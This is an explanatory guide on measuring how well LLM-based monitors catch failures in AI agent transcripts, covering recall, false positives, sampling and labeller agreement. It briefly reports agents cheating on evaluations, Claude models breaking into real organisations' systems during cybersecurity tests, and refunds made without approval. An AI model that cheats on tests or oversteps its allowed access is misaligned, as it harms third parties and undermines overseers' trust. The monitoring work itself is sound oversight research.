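# Measuring recall and false positives of LLM-based failure detectors without a complete list of failures

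## What recall and the false-positive rate measure, and which numbers are missing

An LLM-based failure detector is a large language model (LLM) instructed to read records of an AI system's activity and flag those in which something went wrong. Each record, called a transcript, contains everything that happened in one run or conversation, including the messages, the system's calls to tools such as a web browser, the tools' output and the system's reasoning, if it was logged. A failure is an event in a transcript that meets a written definition of something gone wrong. It can be a plain error, such as refunding the wrong amount, or misconduct, such as copying a test answer from the internet. Some authors call the detector a monitor, judge, scanner or auditor.

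Recall is the share of all real failures that an LLM-based detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of failure-free transcripts that it flags. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a count of all the failures, including those that nobody has noticed.

In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described a detector that looks for cheating in tests of AI agents (systems that use tools and choose their own next step). The detector's prompt has three parts:

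- a rubric of the known ways to cheat on that particular test, with examples of what to include and exclude, plus a category for anything else
- the transcript
- background on the task, including its intended solution

Three different models review each transcript. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10 for each kind of cheating it finds, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. For its published results, CAISI counted a detection when the models' average confidence was at least 5. This threshold is part of the detector, because raising it to 8 would produce fewer correct detections and fewer false positives, even with the same models and prompt.

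People build LLM-based failure detectors because they have more transcripts than they can read. In a single case study, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, went through 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. CAISI points out that spot checks may miss behaviour as infrequent as cheating. A run's final score doesn't show how the agent got it, either. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes a software bug and gets the same score whether it understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's history.

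Keyword search is cheaper to run than a language model, but it misses too much. In *SEVEN SIMPLE STEPS FOR LOG ANALYSIS IN AI SYSTEMS*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which an agent had refused its task by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They got a few hits. Reading further, they found clear refusals with no obvious keyword, so they wrote a description of four degrees of refusal and had a language model apply it.

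### The four cells

Take an invented archive of 10,000 transcripts. In 200 of them there is a failure (never more than one per transcript, to keep the counting simple). A detector reads the whole archive and flags 300 transcripts, and 150 of those do contain a failure. Every transcript then falls into one of four cells:

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 150 | 300 |
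| Not flagged | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Four rates come out of this table.

- Recall is 150 of the 200 failures, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is 150 of the 9,800 failure-free transcripts, or 1.5%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are real failures, is 150 of 300, or 50%.
- Prevalence, the share of transcripts that contain a failure, is 200 of 10,000, or 2%.

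The false-positive rate differs from the share of flags that are wrong. For these 150 transcripts, the first is 1.5% and the second is 50%. The gap is large because failures are rare. For the same reason, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using a monitor with low precision to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

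Complete tables of this kind exist for small collections. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in a test of airline customer-service agents. The "failures" here are mistakes in the test rather than in the agents' conduct, but the arithmetic is the same. People checked all 50 tasks, whether or not a model had flagged them, so every cell of the table can be filled in. They found 25 faulty tasks. GPT-5, reading transcripts of failed runs, flagged 35 tasks, 23 of them correctly, which gives a recall of 92% and a precision of 66%. The other 12 were among the 25 sound tasks, so its false-positive rate was 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on all three measures, flagging 24 of the faulty tasks and 9 of the sound ones. However, the human checkers started from a first set of verdicts by the models, which may have biased them toward agreeing.

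### What the archive's owner can see

Nobody has done that for the archive of 10,000 transcripts. The detector flagged 300 of them, and the owner's staff read all 300, confirming 150 failures and dismissing 150 false alarms. These counts fill the top row of the table. For the bottom row, the owner knows only the total, 9,700, and not how many of those transcripts contain missed failures.

Call the number of missed failures *m*. Recall is then 150 / (150 + *m*), and nothing in the review of the flags constrains *m*. All three rows below fit exactly what the owner has seen:

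| Missed failures (*m*) | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 50% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 75% | 50% | 1.53% | 2.0% |
| 450 | 25% | 50% | 1.60% | 6.0% |

The detector is excellent in the first row and misses three out of four failures in the last, but the flags, confirmed failures and precision are the same in every row. Finding 150 failures therefore doesn't support any claim about coverage. Reading the flagged transcripts more carefully won't help, because the missing information is in transcripts that the detector did not flag.

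The false-positive rate, on the other hand, hardly moves. Its denominator is the number of failure-free transcripts, which is 9,850 − *m*, and as long as failures are rare that is close to the size of the archive whatever *m* may be. An owner who has reviewed every flag therefore knows the false-positive rate quite well and the recall not at all. (If there are too many flags to review, or the reviewers make mistakes, the false-positive rate becomes uncertain too.)

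CAISI had people validate each instance of successful cheating that it reported, which is good evidence that those instances are real but doesn't show how many others there were. For the most serious failures, evaluators would most like to know about the ones they missed. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are so rare that people can easily sort the true flags from the false ones by hand, so evaluators should focus on avoiding misses.

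Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The models were supposed to break into mock computer systems, but in three incidents they got into the systems of real organisations. Readers in July could tell from this that there had been at least three such incidents, but not how many there had been in total.

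There were at least four incidents in total. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set of runs that its original search had missed. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that a scan of these runs turned up another incident, from January. The July review had therefore found three of at least four incidents, so its recall was at most 75% across all the runs Anthropic wanted to know about. Recall may well have been perfect on the 141,006 runs under review, since the missed transcripts were not among them. A recall figure applies only to a stated set of transcripts, and a failure in a transcript that was never gathered is missed just as much as one the detector reads and overlooks.

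Anthropic then ran a much larger search. It filtered roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. This found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is considerably better evidence than the July count, because the scan could have missed the four known incidents and didn't. But four is a small number, and the company already knew about them when it set up the scan. Claude also didn't review the roughly 472 million transcripts that the filter excluded. The filter seems sensible for this purpose, because an attack over the internet can hardly avoid leaving an address somewhere, but someone would still have to measure how often it misses an incident.

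### Recall on its own

Even if the owner knew the detector's recall, they would learn little from it without the false-positive rate. A detector that flags all 10,000 transcripts has a recall of 100%, but the owner would still have to read the whole archive. A detector that flags three in four transcripts at random has an expected recall of 75%, the same as the detector in the worked example, even though its flags are unrelated to which transcripts contain failures. The false-positive rate is also inadequate by itself, because a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero.

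Detectors like this exist in practice. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles each request correctly and a program then inserts a single fault at a known step. This gave 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones that needed no human labels. One judge, a small model (8 billion parameters) instructed to check every step, caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs.

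A second, larger judge (14 billion parameters) is more instructive because its numbers look respectable. It saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, leave the reply unchanged. The judge had a recall of between 34% and 76% on those four kinds, but it could not have detected these faults because the text it saw was identical to the text from the corresponding clean run. Its recall was the rate at which it flagged clean runs of the same sort. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of the 100 clean runs.

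A detector that flags at random has a recall equal to its false-positive rate, so the gap between the two shows how well a detector tells failures from non-failures. The detector in the archive does this well, with 75% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate. GPT-5 in the airline test does it less well than its 92% recall suggests, because its false-positive rate is 48%.

Published evaluations often report neither recall nor the false-positive rate. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) observe in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* that evaluations of agents rarely report whether a detector's label fits the transcript it describes.

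### How sure a measured rate is

These rates are measured on a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample, and it is narrower for larger samples. If someone drew many samples and calculated a range from each in the same way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value.

Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised 0 false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the interval for its false-positive rate reaches up to 3.6%. So few runs can't rule out a rate that would produce about 350 false alarms among the archive's 9,800 failure-free transcripts, which is more than the example detector produces.

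*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports both rates with their intervals for a judge that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: a detection rate of 55% (44% to 65%) and a false-positive rate of 5.2% (2.0% to 13%). These rates replaced two assumed values, both outside the measured intervals, in a simulation of a cheaper scheme that calls the judge only at some steps. With the assumed values, the scheme kept 82% of the detection achieved by judging every step, but with the measured values it kept 43%.

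### Ways to fill the empty cells

Splitting the 9,700 unflagged transcripts into missed failures and clean runs requires information other than the detector's own flags. The most direct way to get it is to read a random sample of the archive in full and list every failure. Since failures are rare, most of the sample will contain none, and it can take less reading to sample only the unflagged transcripts, which Dubois and colleagues advise for any scanner that reports only its positive findings. One can also plant failures in transcripts and count how many the detector catches, as Mohammadi did, or run several detectors and use the overlap between their catches to estimate how many failures they all missed. Measuring the false-positive rate requires transcripts that people have read and found free of failures. Where people cannot read enough transcripts, another model can supply the labels,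 provided that someone checks enough of them to correct for its errors. Each of these methods needs a written definition of a failure first, because two people who define it differently will get different counts for the same four cells.

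## Deciding what counts as one failure and when a flag has found it

### Which transcripts are in scope

The archive's owner has to decide which transcripts to include before anyone can list the failures in them. Owners often drop some. Dubois and colleagues, for example, removed empty and incomplete runs before they searched for refusals, which left 1,247 transcripts. That is reasonable for many purposes, but the runs that crashed or hit a limit may be the ones where something went wrong. Leaving them out can change a result a lot. When Adeniji and colleagues had AI agents solve arithmetic problems, one model was right in 83% of all runs, but in 95% of the runs that produced an answer.

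People who build test sets also select for clear errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) starts from 2,790 labelled transcripts, of which 1,890 contain an error. Its test set keeps 1,000 of those, in which each error has clear boundaries and evidence inside the transcript. This makes detectors easier to compare, but recall on the 1,000 probably overstates recall on the 1,890, because vague errors are probably harder to find.

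Some activity never reaches the transcript. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that many commercial models don't reveal their reasoning, so the original mistake may lie in a step that nobody can read. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) planted a different kind of hidden failure, in which an agent's action has no effect on the data it was supposed to change. A judge that read the full transcript but not the stored data flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. Their system, Sauron, which compares the transcript with the data, caught every failure of this kind without a false alarm. An owner can either collect such outside evidence or limit the claim to failures visible in the transcripts, in which case a recall of 75% means 75% of the visible failures.

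### What counts as one failure

So far, no transcript in the invented archive had more than one failure. Real transcripts often have several, often connected. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $40 kettle. At step 3 the agent opens the wrong order, which is for a $90 blender. At step 6 it refunds $90 without the manager's approval that company policy requires for refunds above $50. The detector raises a single flag, for the missing approval at step 6.

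| Unit | Failures in the transcript | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Step | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Distinct failure | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Some test sets, including the one Raj and colleagues built, list only the first error that has consequences. Under that rule, the detector's recall in this example is zero, because it missed that error, the wrong order.

The right unit depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reads every flagged transcript in full, the transcript is a sensible unit, because one flag leads the reader to all three errors. If engineers want to know how often agents open the wrong order, they need to count distinct failures.

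The choice of unit makes a large difference in practice. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 148 transcripts in which agents either answer research questions from the GAIA test or fix software bugs from the SWE-bench test. Expert labellers went through each transcript step by step and marked 841 errors, which lie in 575 of the 1,987 steps and in 144 of the 148 transcripts. With the transcript as the unit, TRAIL is nearly useless for testing a detector, because flagging every transcript gives 100% recall and 97% precision, and only four clean transcripts remain for measuring the false-positive rate. With the step as the unit, there are 1,412 clean steps. With the distinct failure as the unit, the false-positive rate has no natural denominator, since nobody can count the failures that didn't happen, but the number of false flags per transcript is a usable substitute.

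Recall also depends on how scores are averaged. Sanayei and colleagues calculate their scores on TRAIL for each transcript and then take the mean. A detector that finds the only failure in one transcript and none of the nine in another would have a mean recall of 50%, despite finding only one of the ten failures.

The definition also has to specify whether unsuccessful attempts count, such as when an agent tries to open a file of test answers and gets an error message. If 80 of the archive's 200 failures are unsuccessful attempts, and the detector flags 45 of these and 105 of the 120 that succeeded, its recall is 75% with the unsuccessful attempts and 88% without them. For misconduct, it seems better to include unsuccessful attempts, labelled as such, because the agent may succeed next time.

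Each failure also needs a severity label. TRAIL's labellers rated the impact of each error as low, medium or high. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions account for 353 of the 841 errors, and about 44% of this group had a low impact. Failures of outside services are rare in TRAIL, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that they can be catastrophic. A detector could miss all of them and barely lower its overall recall, so an owner who cares about serious failures should report recall on serious failures separately. Labellers also need a written rule for rating severity. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) found a TRAIL transcript in which an agent repeatedly sends the same kind of malformed command to scroll down a page. The labellers rated this error medium at two steps and low at another.

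Finally, the detector's question may not apply to a transcript. "Did the agent rely on a wrong tool result?" has no useful answer when every tool result was right. Even when a result was wrong, the transcript may not show whether the agent relied on it. One of the detectors that Adeniji and colleagues examined looks for the wrong number, or the correct one, later in the transcript, and can't classify the case if neither appears. For one model this happened with 56 of 155 wrong results, and with 6 of the same 155 after the researchers improved the detector. Labeling undecided cases "no failure" may hide missed failures, and giving that label to transcripts where the question doesn't apply makes the false-positive rate look lower than it is. "Not applicable" and "cannot tell" should therefore be separate labels.

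### When a flag has found a failure

Many detectors return an open list of flags for each transcript, such as "missing approval at step 6; rude reply at step 8". Scoring these flags requires a rule for deciding which of them found which listed failures. The rule can require a flag and a failure to have the same place, the same category or both. A detector that answers yes or no for each transcript needs no such rule.

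TRAIL shows how much this matters, because its labellers gave each error both a step and one of 21 categories. The table gives the share of labelled errors that three detectors found:

| Detector | GAIA, place | GAIA, place and category | SWE-bench, place | SWE-bench, place and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| TRAIL's own judge with GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
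| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The 2025 row comes from Deshpande and colleagues, and the other two come from Sanayei and colleagues, who published theirs in October 2026. They standardised the place labels before scoring, so the rows are not strictly comparable across years. Sauron has the best scores here. Depending on the rule, its recall is 73% or 44% on the research transcripts and 43% or 10% on the software transcripts.

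This drop comes partly from the detectors' errors and partly from the labels. In one transcript, an agent skipped a search it was supposed to run and made up an answer. TRAIL lists this event twice, as "goal deviation" and as "instruction non-compliance". Madvil and colleagues argue that the two definitions describe the same thing. A detector that flags the event once, under either name, has found the right step but only one of the two listed errors. The labels are no more reliable about where an error occurred. The labellers placed the malformed scroll command error on the tool's step twice and on the model's step twice, so a detector that always places it on the model's step would match two of the four labels.

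Madvil and colleagues at the company Deepchecks report that their own system scores 82% for place and 62% for place and category on the GAIA transcripts. These scores can't be compared with Sauron's lower scores, because the two papers use the same names for different measures. Madvil and colleagues report precision, the share of the detector's flags that match a labelled error, while Sanayei and colleagues report recall, the share of labelled errors that the detector found.

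Recall alone is still not enough. Flagging all 1,987 steps of TRAIL under all 21 categories would find every error, but at most about 2% of the roughly 42,000 flags would be correct.

Some researchers count a flag as correct if it falls near the failure, even if it misses the exact step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a system that looks for the one critical step in a failed run. Its prediction falls on that step or up to three steps before it in 50% of runs, and within five steps on either side in 73%. The narrower window is for automatic intervention, where a flag after the error may come too late, but someone debugging can still use a flag a few steps after the error.

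But with a wide window, more lucky guesses count as hits. Naagarajan and Streif gave a GPT-4o judge the name, status and attributes of each step in TRAIL's transcripts. The judge never picked the exact step that was labelled, but it came within two steps in 18% of the transcripts. They report that these transcripts are about 32 steps long. A five-step window covers about 16% of that, so a random guess would have done almost as well.

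The rule also has to cover flags that could match more than one failure. Suppose the detector had written "the agent mishandled the refund at step 6". This could refer to the wrong amount, the missing approval or both. The detector has found one of the three failures if each flag may match only one, or two if a flag may match everything it plausibly covers. The second option rewards vague flags, since "something went wrong with this order" would match all three. A fair compromise is to credit a flag only with the failures that its written explanation describes.

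Duplicates don't affect recall as long as a failure counts as found once, but they do affect precision. If a detector flags one real failure five times and raises five false alarms, half of its flags are correct. After merging the duplicates, it's one in six. (A flag that matches nothing may also be a real failure that the labellers missed.)

Sometimes the detector returns nothing usable. Madvil and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 as a judge that reads a whole transcript at once, but 23% of the SWE-bench transcripts were too long for it, and they left these out of its score. Deshpande and colleagues found that detectors do worse on longer transcripts, so the judge would probably have done badly on the excluded ones. If failures are spread evenly and a detector finds half of those in the 77% of transcripts that fit, its recall over the whole set is about 39%. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) uses a safer rule: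 it keeps every transcript in the denominator and counts an invalid answer as an error.

### Whether labellers agree

Even with all these rules in writing, two people may label the same transcript differently. When failures are rare, the percentage of transcripts on which they agree makes their labelling look more consistent than it is. If two labellers each marked 200 of the archive's 10,000 transcripts as failures at random, they would still agree on about 96% of the 10,000, nearly all as "no failure".

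Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the two labellers read the archive properly and each list 200 failures, with 100 on both lists. They disagree on 200 transcripts, so they agree on 98%. They would agree on 96.08% by chance, so kappa is (98 − 96.08) / (100 − 96.08), or 0.49.

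Not every benchmark reports annotator agreement. Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement on TRAIL because reviewers changed only 5% to 6% of the steps they checked. Most steps contain no error, so that figure would be low even if the reviewers had disputed a large share of the errors.

The October 2026 audit by Adeniji and colleagues is an example of poor agreement. They gave agents a calculator that returned a wrong number 15% of the time, and ran eight models on 500 school maths problems, twice each, for up to 1,000 transcripts per model. Because they had corrupted the calculator, they knew both the right number and the number the agent had received. They then ran detectors on the transcripts. These detectors use fixed rules rather than language models, but their labels raise the same problem.

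The verification detector is meant to show whether an agent checked the calculator's result. It counts any repeat of an earlier calculation as a check. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but the agent used 6 and got the right answer. The detector recorded no check. Depending on the model, agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the wrong results whose later use the researchers could trace.

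One of the researchers compared the detector's verification labels with his or her own reading of 81 transcripts from a smaller pilot. The published counts give this table:

| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: not checked | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

They agree on 67 of 81 transcripts, or 82.7%. By chance, both would label 1.5% of transcripts "checked" and 74.3% "not checked", for an expected agreement of 75.8%. Kappa is therefore (82.7 − 75.8) / (100 − 75.8), or 0.29. In most of the disagreements, the detector counted a repeat as a check when it wasn't one, for instance because the agent was stuck in a loop.

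This kappa of 0.29 describes the pilot transcripts, not the thousands in the main run. The reviewer also chose the transcripts and could see the detector's labels. In a better designed check, two annotators who saw no labels read 40 randomly chosen pilot transcripts. They agreed with each other on verification in 30 of them, which also gives a kappa of 0.29. People evidently disagree about what counts as checking, so the detector's crudeness is not the only problem.

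Low agreement between labellers undermines any recall figure, because recall depends on whose list is in the denominator. In the example with 100 shared failures, a detector that reproduced one labeller's list perfectly would have 100% recall against that list and 50% against the other. If each labeller listed 200 failures and their kappa were 0.29, they would share only about 61, and the same detector would have about 30% recall against the second list. Labelling more transcripts would narrow the confidence interval around each figure but would not bring the two figures closer together.

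Adeniji and colleagues estimated the recall of their flag for silent corrections at 50% using one annotator's labels and 71% using the other's. Eight of the misses behind the 50% estimate were cases where the agent had run the same calculation again, which the written definition excludes. Removing those eight raises that estimate to 83%.

Better wording can prevent some of this disagreement. The same annotators agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which number the agent had carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 on whether that made it a silent correction. Sanayei and colleagues found the same pattern on a different test. They reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with human labellers, and 62 were about how to read the criterion, not about what had happened. So it helps to ask labellers narrow factual questions ("Did the agent run the calculation again?") and then apply the written definition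 to their answers to reach a verdict.

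## Building a failure inventory by reading a random sample in full

To build a failure inventory, people read a random sample of the archive's transcripts in full and list every failure they find. The share of those failures that the detector had flagged estimates its recall on the whole archive. This works because a random sample contains flagged and unflagged transcripts in about the same proportions as the archive, so missed failures appear in it at about the same rate as in the archive.

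### Drawing the transcripts

The sample must not depend on the detector's verdicts. A sample taken only from the 300 flagged transcripts would give a recall of 100%, whatever the detector had missed elsewhere. Less obvious selection methods also bias the sample. Transcripts that customers complained about over-represent the failures that customers notice. Short transcripts are quick to read, but their failures are probably easier to find. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), reviewers checked 53 discrepancies between published social-science results and an AI agent's reproductions of them. All 53 came from four short papers that the researchers had chosen deliberately. This let the reviewers reuse what they had learned about each paper, but the results may not carry over to long papers.

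A simple way to draw a random sample is to turn each transcript's ID into a number with a hash function, which scrambles the ID in a fixed way, and then read the transcripts in the order of those numbers. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes such a draw, with AI agents as the reviewers. It began with 25 failed runs from each of four tests and later grew to 125 from each, and the first labels stayed valid because the order was fixed. The archive's owner could read 400 transcripts this way and continue to 1,000 if there is money left, but should not stop at 400 because the recall looks good.

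Hard-to-read transcripts have to stay in the sample. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written physics solutions, physicists labelled 174 of 237 solutions. If the 63 unlabelled solutions were harder than the rest, a recall figure based on the 174 would probably be too high. An owner who leaves some transcripts unread should report them as unread rather than replace them with easier ones.

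### Writing and piloting the codebook

The people reading the sample need a codebook, which defines a failure, gives rules for counting and rating failures, and shows examples of what to include and exclude. Writing a good one requires reading transcripts first. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts read the logs, code, data files and reports of AI research agents without a checklist, wrote down whatever failures they saw, and regrouped them until further reading produced no new kinds. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) did the same in *MASIF* for systems in which several AI agents work together, which took three people three rounds on 45 transcripts. Reading 45 transcripts is enough only for common failures, because a kind that occurs in 1% of transcripts has a 64% chance of not appearing in any of them.

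Next, several people pilot the draft codebook by applying it to the same few transcripts. In the physics study, six annotators scored 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step the error was in. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries out an idea that it may later drop. The pilot let the researchers set a rule for this and remove two questions with too little agreement before the physicists did the main annotation.

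The pilot transcripts should not be part of the sample, because the readers will have discussed them. The second annotator for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) practised on a separate set before labelling 150 failures and 50 steps without a failure. If the definition changes after the readers have started on the sample, they have to reread the transcripts they have finished, or the inventory will mix two definitions.

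### Reading in pairs, in full and without the flags

Two people should read each transcript from beginning to end. To get to know an archive, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or a few turns around an interesting moment. That is too little for an inventory. A reader who opened the kettle transcript around step 6 would see a $90 refund without a manager's approval, but could easily miss that the agent had opened the wrong order at step 3. *Harness-Bench* (2026) warns that a step missing from an excerpt may still have happened elsewhere in the run.

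The readers must not see the detector's flags. A reader who sees a flag will look there first and may look less carefully elsewhere, so the inventory will resemble the detector's output and recall will look too high. Dubois and colleagues also recommend hiding the flags, and add that readers should get the transcripts in random order and shouldn't know what result the researchers expect.

Many researchers don't follow this advice because blind reading is slow. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, or roughly 50,000 English words. The researchers considered unguided reading prohibitively slow, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 propose a few possible error locations, which one person then checked and corrected. Claude Opus 4.6 was not one of the models under test, so no detector was scored against its own proposals, but failures that language models in general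 tend to overlook are still unlikely to get onto the list. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a stronger version of this shortcut, in which a model drafted the labels and two people then reviewed each complete transcript.

Huang and colleagues measured how much such a draft can leave out. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the failures, and two people then audited 45 transcripts. Of the 73 listed failures that both people reviewed, they agreed on keeping 64 and did not agree on rejecting any. But they also added 21 failures that the model had not listed, which they would have missed if they had only checked the model's entries.

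The second reader also catches accidental errors. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator judged 60 episodes and pressed "n" instead of "y" in three of them, an error rate of 5%. Suppose a lone reader makes keypress errors at that rate on 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a failure. The reader will miss one real failure and add about 49 false ones. A detector with 75% recall will have flagged almost none of the false ones, so its measured recall will fall to about 22%. Readers should therefore have to give a step and a quotation for every failure they list, so that a wrong keypress alone can't add a false one.

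### Settling disagreements

When the two readers disagree, a third person usually decides. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used this process for a random 30% of the transcripts from three agents and had one person read each of the others. That is enough to measure agreement, but the list omits any failures that the single readers missed in the other 70%.

Majority voting is a bad way to decide which failures belong in an inventory, because a reader who didn't list a failure has often just not noticed it. Voting suits questions that every reader has answered, such as whether a given refund broke the rules. In Huang and colleagues' study, only 5 of the 21 added failures were found by both readers, so requiring both to find a failure would have deleted the other 16. The adjudicator should instead go back to the transcript and decide whether the event meets the definition.

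Adjudicators need to check the evidence as well as the verdicts. Madvil and colleagues found labels in TRAIL whose written justification contradicts the passage they mark. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that fix software by using it on screen, adjudicators reviewed 110 points on which two reviewers differed and changed the first reviewer's label on 17. The original labels are also worth keeping, because nobody can calculate the readers' agreement from the final verdicts alone. Adjudicators should not ask a language model for its opinion. The physics researchers disclosed that they had accidentally done so for about three disputed solutions, because a model was still selected from an earlier task.

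### Failures that fit no category, and uncertain cases

Even after a good pilot, some failures won't fit the codebook. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, every remaining disagreement involved an agent that asked the user a clarifying question and included a spurious option among the answers. The list of failure types didn't include this. Without an "other" category, readers will either leave out such a case or misclassify it. Leaving it out does more damage, because the kinds of failure nobody thought of are likely to be missing from the detector's instructions too.

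Readers also need a written rule for when to choose "cannot tell". In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, two annotators agreed on the source of an error in only 48% of cases, largely because one of them chose "unsure" more often. In *CUA-SWE*, many disagreements were about whether something hadn't happened or just wasn't shown in the transcript.

The owner can account for uncertain cases by reporting recall as a range. Suppose the readers list 20 clear failures, of which the detector flagged 15, and 6 uncertain cases, of which it flagged 2. Recall is lowest if the 4 unflagged cases are the only uncertain ones that are real failures, which gives 15 of 24, or 63%. It is highest if only the 2 flagged ones are real, which gives 17 of 22, or 77%. Dropping the uncertain cases gives 75% and leaves out this range.

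### Keeping part of the sample unseen

Engineers will want to use the inventory to improve the detector. Suppose they study the five failures it missed, add an instruction for each to the prompt, and rerun the detector on the same transcripts. It may now catch all 20, but that only shows that the new instructions fit those five cases. The archive holds about 180 other failures, and some will be of kinds the engineers haven't seen. Choosing the detector's threshold on the same transcripts causes a milder version of the same problem.

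The owner should therefore set aside part of the sample before any tuning begins, and score the finished detector on it once. Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) did this in *InterA11y* with a detector of accessibility errors on web pages. They developed it on 682 small test cases and measured its recall on 197 elements from real pages. They labelled those elements using most of the steps above. They drew 300 elements at random and removed those out of scope, leaving 211. An outside expert and a team member separately labelled each one, and another expert settled the 14 disagreements. They then excluded 14 more elements as unreliable, for instance because the page had changed, leaving the 197. The detector's average recall was 79%.

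### What it costs

At a prevalence of 2%, a sample of 1,000 transcripts contains about 20 failures, though by chance it could easily be 13 or 28. If the detector caught 15 of the 20, its estimated recall is 75%, with an exact 95% interval of 51% to 91%. (An exact interval is calculated from the binomial distribution, because the usual bell-curve approximation is unreliable for so few cases.) The 980 transcripts without failures take up nearly all of the reading time but don't make the recall estimate more precise.

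Such a wide interval is still useful. Before anyone read the sample, the owner could not rule out that the detector had missed 450 failures, which would make its recall 25%. If it had, the prevalence would have been 6%, and the sample would have contained about 60 failures instead of 20.

To get the interval down to 5 points on either side, the owner needs about

1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 288 failures

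and, at 2% prevalence, 288 / 0.02 = 14,400 transcripts, which is more than the archive holds. This formula treats the archive as part of an endless stream, which is appropriate if the owner wants to use the recall figure for next month's transcripts too. For a claim about these 10,000 transcripts only, the requirement is smaller, because the sample makes up a large share of the archive's 200 failures. It falls to 288 / (1 + 287/200), or about 118 failures, which still means reading about 5,900 transcripts.

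The table uses the endless-stream version and assumes that one person needs half an hour per transcript, so that two readers need an hour between them:

| Transcripts read | Expected failures | Caught by the detector | 95% interval for recall | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 6 | 35% to 97% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 51% to 91% | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 30 | 59% to 87% | 2,000 |
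| 5,000 | 100 | 75 | 65% to 83% | 5,000 |

Half an hour is optimistic, since a transcript as long as those in *SearchAuditor* takes more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed. Setting aside transcripts for tuning also makes the recall estimate less precise. If 300 of the 1,000 go to the engineers, the other 700 contain about 14 failures, and a detector that catches 10 of them has a recall of 71%, with an interval of 42% to 92%.

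All of these intervals assume that the failures are unrelated. If 8 of the 20 come from the same broken refund tool, the detector will probably catch all 8 or miss all 8, so the uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Adeniji and colleagues gave their agents each maths problem twice, so they calculated intervals that treat the two runs of a problem as a group.

The method is unreliable for serious failures. If the archive contains 10 of them, a sample of 1,000 will contain one on average, and about one sample in three will contain none. An owner who cares about these failures needs a sampling design that finds them with less reading, or other evidence.

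### How two published studies did it

The April 2026 guide by Dubois and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, gives four validation steps: run the scanner, choose a validation set from its results, have people label that set, and calculate the scores. Unlike the procedure above, the guide recommends sampling separately from passed and failed runs, from verdicts near the threshold or with low confidence, and from every category the scanner can return. Readers find more failures per hour this way than with a simple random draw. But the set differs in make-up from the archive, so the owner has to reweight the counts before calculating the archive's recall.

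Dubois and colleagues advise getting labels from one careful reader for facts such as whether a tool call succeeded, from several readers for matters of judgement, and from experts for specialised topics. If a behaviour is very rare, they suggest first running a broader scanner and having people read what it flags. For example, to find cheating by web search, the scanner could flag any internet use. This is a good way to collect examples, but it can't show how many failures the broader scanner missed.

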